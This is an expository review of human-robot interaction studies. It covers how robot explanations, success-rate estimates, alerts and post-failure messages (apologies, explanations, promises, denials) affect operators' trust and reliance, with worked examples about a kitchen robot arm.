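The weight α on the robot's planned movement grows with the robot's confidence in its guess about what the person wants. Suppose a person pushes the hand 0.10 to the right, towards a mug, while the robot is fairly sure that they want the bowl and plans to move 0.10 to the left. With α at 0.8, the combined movement is 0.2 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.10 = −0.06, so the hand moves left. Without a display, the person can only guess why the arm is resisting.

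Twenty-five people used the arm to put groceries on shelves and to sort recycling. In some rounds a screen outlined the robot's guess at the object they wanted, or outlined every candidate with a confidence score. In others a voice named the guess, or read out the likely objects with their scores. All four versions made the robot's guess match the person's assigned goal more of the time and change fewer times. The full list of scores gave no significant advantage over the single outline.

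This measure is closer to real reliance than a questionnaire because people were controlling the arm as they used the information. However, the researchers counted changes in the robot's guess and called them "corrective inputs", without counting the corrections themselves. They also didn't measure whether people let the arm continue when they should have stopped it.

Only the single outline raised trust ratings significantly, from 4.56 to 5.52 out of 7, and only in the recycling task. Choosing displays by trust alone would have ruled out the other three, including two that people found useful for at least one task.

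The method needs a robot that has an explicit guess to show. For many VLAs, engineers would have to add a step that outputs a target, and then check that the robot's movement matches it.

### A number instead of a reason

A robot could also report how likely it is to succeed, without giving reasons. Suppose the kitchen arm accurately reports a 95% chance of success before 60 of the 100 runs, 70% before 30 and 20% before the last 10. It succeeds in 57 + 21 + 2 = 80 runs, as before. An operator who accepts every run rated above 50% accepts 78 good runs and 12 bad ones, and correctly rejects 8 bad ones, for a total of 86 right decisions. That is more than with the diagnostic explanation, even though the operator learns nothing about why the arm acts as it does.

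The number also lets the operator take costs into account. If a failure costs *c* times as much as a needless interruption, accepting a run with a chance of success *p* has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*c*, and stopping it has an expected cost of *p*. Accepting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a failure is ten times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%, so the operator should accept only the 60 runs rated 95%. The operator then makes only 74 right decisions, but the total loss is 3 × 10 + 23 = 53, compared with 122 for accepting everything above 50%.

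*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how people without robotics training use such information. Its 16 tasks, such as moving a bottle of tea to a refrigerator door, came from published tests of learned robots. Before each task, participants saw some combination of four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, a prediction of how it would fail, its success rate on a similar task, and how it had failed at that similar task. They said how confident they were, then watched a recording of the robot succeeding or failing. The analysis covers 101 people.

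All four facts made people feel better informed. Afterwards, 84% said the record on a similar task was useful, and 79% said the same of the robot's estimate. But only the estimate significantly improved their predictions, which were right 61.9% of the time when they had it.

A person who always predicted success would have matched or beaten that figure, because the robots succeeded in about 66% of attempts on average. Part of the shortfall comes from the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. The comparison between estimates and track records also favored the estimates, which were success rates that researchers had measured on those exact tasks. The experiment supports the claim that a success rate for the task at hand is more useful than one for a similar task. A robot facing a task it has never tried would have to estimate its own success rate and would often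 get it wrong.

Descriptions of failures didn't improve predictions or make people more comfortable. They might help in a way the study didn't measure, since someone who knows that a robot tends to drop vases can be ready to catch one.

A bad confidence estimate can do harm. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that AI agents' expressed confidence may mislead people, and proposes testing whether measured reliability would calibrate their trust better. The drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included alerts on which the classifier was confident but wrong, so that participants could not do well by following its confidence. People can also misread accurate estimates. When participants in Sheidlower's experiment felt surest that a robot would succeed, its average success rate was only about 76%. Estimates that are too cautious cause underreliance, because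 people tend to rely less on systems that express uncertainty, according to studies summarised in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

### Workload and timing

An operator who has to read or listen has less attention left for the robot. In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, no participants preferred the version that read out several objects with their scores for shelving, and only 8% preferred it for recycling. One person said it was so distracting that they couldn't concentrate on the task. The amount of detail people preferred on the screen also varied with the scene. For the simple shelving task, 52% preferred to see every score, while for the cluttered recycling task, 48% preferred the single outline.

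In a comparison by Young and colleagues, satisfaction with the guide robot was 3.74 out of 5 when it generated a message every three seconds and 3.26 when it did so every two. The faster version also used a longer history of camera images, so message frequency may not be the only cause. The two blind or visually impaired participants didn't report being overloaded by the faster version, and may have needed the extra information that sighted participants found tiring. Two people are too few to settle that, but their responses are a good reason not to tune such a system on sighted volunteers alone.

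A robot can also alert its operator only when it needs help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares a robot that never alerts its operator, one that does so whenever a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, and one that has learned when to ask. The learned version tends to ask when the robot is performing poorly on its own and a person can probably help. In tests with people and a physical robot, it sent fewer alerts than the threshold version, improved performance and lowered the operators' reported workload. Ratings of trust and of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly. As with Spot's signals and the outlines on Belsare's screen, the behavior of people and robots improved with little change in trust ratings.

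Requests for help, like explanations, depend on the robot's own measurements, which can miss a mistake. A robot that has mistaken the bowl for the mug may detect no problem and so not ask for help.

### Differences between operators

The same explanation can help one operator and hinder another. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) had people work with a simulated robot teammate in the video game Minecraft. Explanations of the teammate's policy improved the performance of novices but worsened that of experts, who could probably already guess what it would do and now had something extra to read. The researchers measured how well the teams did, which is better evidence than a rating, but mistakes in Minecraft cause no physical damage.

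How skilled people think they are doesn't reliably show who needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), supervisors of an exploring robot rated how confident they were about when to step in. Novices gave the highest average rating (7.0), followed closely by experts (6.8), while people with intermediate experience were far less confident (4.17). Only 19 people answered. Yet the novices' interventions worked less well than those of experienced supervisors, and in some situations the robot would have done better if they had left it alone. An explanation that mainly makes such supervisors more confident would not help them.

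Almost all of these experiments lasted a single session, but an owner may live with a robot for years. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that the most important case is a person who overtrusts a robot after many uneventful handovers, which a single session can't reproduce. The robot can also change, through a software update that improves its policy or through wear in its joints, while the owner's beliefs stay as they were in the first week.

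The paper proposes that people experience a robot's limits in structured first sessions, before they use it unsupervised. For the kitchen arm, the installer could put the bowl where the mug usually stands, ask for the mug, and let the owner practise stopping the arm before it grasps the bowl.

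## Explanations after a refusal or a failure

After a kitchen arm puts the bowl on the shelf by mistake, its owner has to decide whether to leave it unsupervised next time. Trust repair is anything a robot does to restore a person's trust after letting them down. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists four common kinds of message. The arm could apologise ("Sorry about the bowl"), explain ("I mistook the bowl for a mug"), promise ("It won't happen again") or deny ("You asked for the bowl"). Researchers think apologies work by encouraging forgiveness and explanations work by informing people. An explanation supports calibrated trust only if it helps the owner judge whether the failure will recur.

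### A robot that declines to help

Robots will sometimes be right to refuse a request. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) describes a robot guide dog that won't go when it isn't safe, and a nurse robot that sets aside a request for water so it can help a patient in distress. It also proposes that users be able to override a refusal, which they can do sensibly only if they know the reason for it.

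In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Players could put out some fires alone but needed the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot declined a call for help. Half the players received only the message "I'm busy." The others read that it couldn't come because it needed to "go help someone evacuate the building first". In both versions, the robot was helping someone out of the building and became available again after 30 seconds. Players rated their trust in the robot nine times during the game, on a scale from 1 to 10.

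| Message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Giving a reason for the rejection did little to reduce the initial loss of trust, which was 3.21 points with the reason and 3.85 without it. But by the end, players who had received the reason had regained 98% of the trust they lost, compared with 51% for the others. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to a rejection and only later weigh the reason for it.

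A longer questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives weaker support. Trust fell by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. Only the larger drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are too close to show that the explanation helped. The messages also differed in more than the reason. "I'm busy" is curt, while "right now" and "first" imply that the robot will come back, which may be what helped.

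Players were probably right to trust the robot again. The reason it gave for refusing was true, it did come back, and players could work out when it might refuse again. But they couldn't check the reason, so a false one might have restored their trust just as well. They also had to use the robot for some fires, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen to rely on it.

Explaining a choice can also leave trust damaged. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, sent participants on a simulated military mission with a human or robot partner who led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Both explanations repaired participants' belief in the partner's ability, but only admitting the error also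 repaired their belief in its goodwill and integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

The lasting doubts about the choice to put speed before safety seem reasonable, because a partner that made that choice once will probably make it again. The recovery of trust after the error is harder to justify, since a partner that missed one threat may miss the next.

### Sending the robot or steering it

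Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, studied what people do after a failure as well as how they rate the robot. They recruited 19 people for an online experiment set in a hospital and analysed data from 16, leaving out three who had not taken it seriously. In each of 60 rounds, participants either sent a simulated robot to deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. They then counted coloured shapes, which stood for medicines. The robot succeeded in 75% of the deliveries it made by itself. After a failure it gave one of four kinds of message:

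- A short explanation, such as "I mixed up the room numbers".
- A long explanation, such as that a smudge on its cameras had confused it, and that a staff member had cleaned the lens so it wouldn't happen again.
- An apology with a promise that it wouldn't happen again.
- A denial, such as that someone had given it the wrong room information.

The researchers modelled trust as a hidden state that is either high or low. The model consists of two sets of probabilities:

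$$P(T_{t+1} \mid T_t, O_t, m_t, a_t), \qquad P(a_t \mid T_t, C_t)$$

The expression on the left gives the chance that trust *T* will be high or low in the next round, given current trust, the delivery's outcome *O*, the robot's message *m* and the person's choice *a*. The expression on the right gives the chance that the person will send the robot alone, given trust and whether the delivery is to one room or several (*C*). Since nobody can observe trust directly, a program searches for the probabilities that best fit the recorded choices.

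When trust was high, people sent the robot alone on all single-room deliveries and 91% of the others. When trust was low, they did so on 51% and 46%. The model estimated these changes in trust:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
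| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial was best at keeping trust high, and the long explanation was best at restoring trust when it was low. Which message works better therefore depends on how much the person trusted the robot before the failure. If a person is equally likely to have high or low trust, the chance of high trust after a long explanation is 0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 42%. After a denial it is 0.5 × 0.88 = 44%. When trust was low, a successful delivery restored it about twice as often as the long explanation did.

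The model's estimates roughly followed participants' own trust ratings, but the estimates are based on little data. Sixteen people played 60 rounds each. Even if they had always sent the robot alone, they would have seen only about 240 failures in total, or about 60 for each kind of message. The researchers report no margins of error.

Under the experiment's scoring, the restored trust was not deserved. A successful delivery by the robot alone earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and steering the robot earned 30. Because the robot succeeded 75% of the time, sending it alone earned an average of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points, less than half as much as steering it. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time for sending it alone to be the better choice. Steering took more effort, which the scoring did not include, but a participant trying to maximise points was right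 to have low trust.

The messages were also not a reliable guide to the next delivery. The success rate stayed at 75% whatever the robot had promised, and each round introduced a robot with a different name, so a clean lens on one robot was no reason to rely on the next.

Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial when the robot was at fault. A true denial can be useful because someone who learns that the room list was wrong can correct it. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025) found that denial repaired trust in a game, as did justifying the mistake or promising to do better. But in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did.

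### Apologies without reasons

Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, tested a way for a robot to repair trust without explaining its failure. A four-legged robot with an arm and a screen fetched foam bricks for 30 participants and, in another task, counted the bricks in a storage area. In each task, it succeeded once and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised aloud and asked for a second chance.

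In the fetching task, average trust fell from 76.5 out of 100 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology. The apology restored 44% of the lost trust in this task and 38% in the counting task. Recovery reached 98% in the firefighting game, but by then players had seen the robot return to work, and even those who received no reason had regained half their trust. Naderi and colleagues measured trust soon after the apology and had no comparison group without one, so some of the recovery might have happened anyway.

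The robot only apologised after its failure, so participants had no new evidence that it could do the job. Their more detailed answers suggest they partly recognised this. In the fetching task, ratings of its warmth recovered to the high 70s, but ratings of its competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. The share of participants willing to give it another task was 90% after one failure and 63% after two. Among the five people with the most negative attitudes to robots, average trust fell further after the first apology. Several pessimistic participants said they would rather have immediate action and a clear explanation.

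When a robot fails, an accurate diagnosis may not raise trust much more than a vague admission. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved six puzzles with a real robot arm, which failed in three of them by freezing, putting a piece in the wrong place or failing to grip one. Afterwards it said nothing, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed grip, it also corrected the mistake.

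For those two faults, participants trusted the robot more after either message than after silence, with no significant difference between the messages. The accurate diagnosis also came with a correction, so it is striking that it didn't do clearly better, although a study of this size could have missed a modest benefit. Even the diagnosis was little help in predicting the next failure. "I didn't fully close my gripper" doesn't explain why the gripper stayed open, and some participants saw the same failure in all three puzzles.

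### Giving up on a useful robot

The case for trust repair is that people may stop using a good machine after seeing it make mistakes. *The role of trust in automation reliance* reports three studies in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had an explanation of why the aid might err.

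An owner who reacted this way to one misplaced bowl could stop using an arm that succeeds 95% of the time, and would then never learn that the failure was rare. Connor Esterwood similarly says in the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023) that even a robot that has improved may not get the chance to show it. *Robot* describes an experiment with 240 people and a robot co-worker, in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore the robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes.

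Messages from a robot may be too weak to repair people's trust in it. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes an analysis by Esterwood and Lionel Robert that combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall benefit of attempting a repair over not attempting one was so small that Esterwood considers it practically meaningless.

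Good performance can restore confidence without any message from the robot. In the betting experiment in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. After two final successes, 95% bet on the robot with at least moderate confidence, whatever they had seen it do before. The successes gave them some reason for this confidence, though two successes are weak evidence of reliability.

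The same experiment suggests that people may be too lenient about mistakes like taking the bowl instead of the mug. Viewers' confidence, rated from −5 to 5, fell by 3.40 when the arm pushed the bottle instead of gripping it, but by only 0.67 when it threw away a stapler instead of the bottle. When it threw away a reusable thermos, confidence didn't fall at all, and 42% of viewers counted the run as a success. The overall difference between failure types narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple tests. If the pattern is real, an honest explanation that the arm took the wrong object may need to lower the owner's trust.

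### Whether the failure will happen again

The drawback of repair is that it can restore reliance on a robot that has not improved. In the studies with the camouflaged soldier, knowing why the aid might err increased people's reliance on bad aids as well as good ones. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found compensation the most effective repair after repeated violations, but compensating for a broken mug doesn't make the robot less likely to break another.

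A more useful explanation helps the owner predict when the robot will fail again. The kitchen arm described earlier succeeds in 80 of 100 runs. Suppose the evening sun shines into its camera in 20 of the 100, and 16 of its 20 failures happen then. If an apology persuades the owner to accept every run, the owner makes 80 right decisions. An owner who loses faith and steps in every time makes only 20. If the arm explains that it confuses mugs with bowls when the sun is in its camera, the owner can step in during those runs and accept the rest. Stepping in is then right 16 times and accepting is right 76 times, for a total of 92 right decisions.

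This works only if the sun is the cause, which an engineer can test by shading the camera and running the arm again. If the sun isn't the cause, the owner will watch the arm at the wrong times.

When a robot promises that a failure won't recur, it makes a prediction but gives no reason to believe it. Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, found that trust fell significantly more when a robot made a promise and broke it than when it gave a general apology. Losing trust is a sensible response to a false prediction, but it comes only after a second failure, when an owner who believed the promise may already have a broken glass.

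Showing that the robot has improved gives people better grounds for trust. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) cites research in which such demonstrations raised trust above its original level. For the kitchen arm, an engineer could add training examples that distinguish mugs from bowls, then let the owner watch the arm work in the evening sun. A short demonstration could still miss a fault. An arm that fails on average one run in five has about an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.
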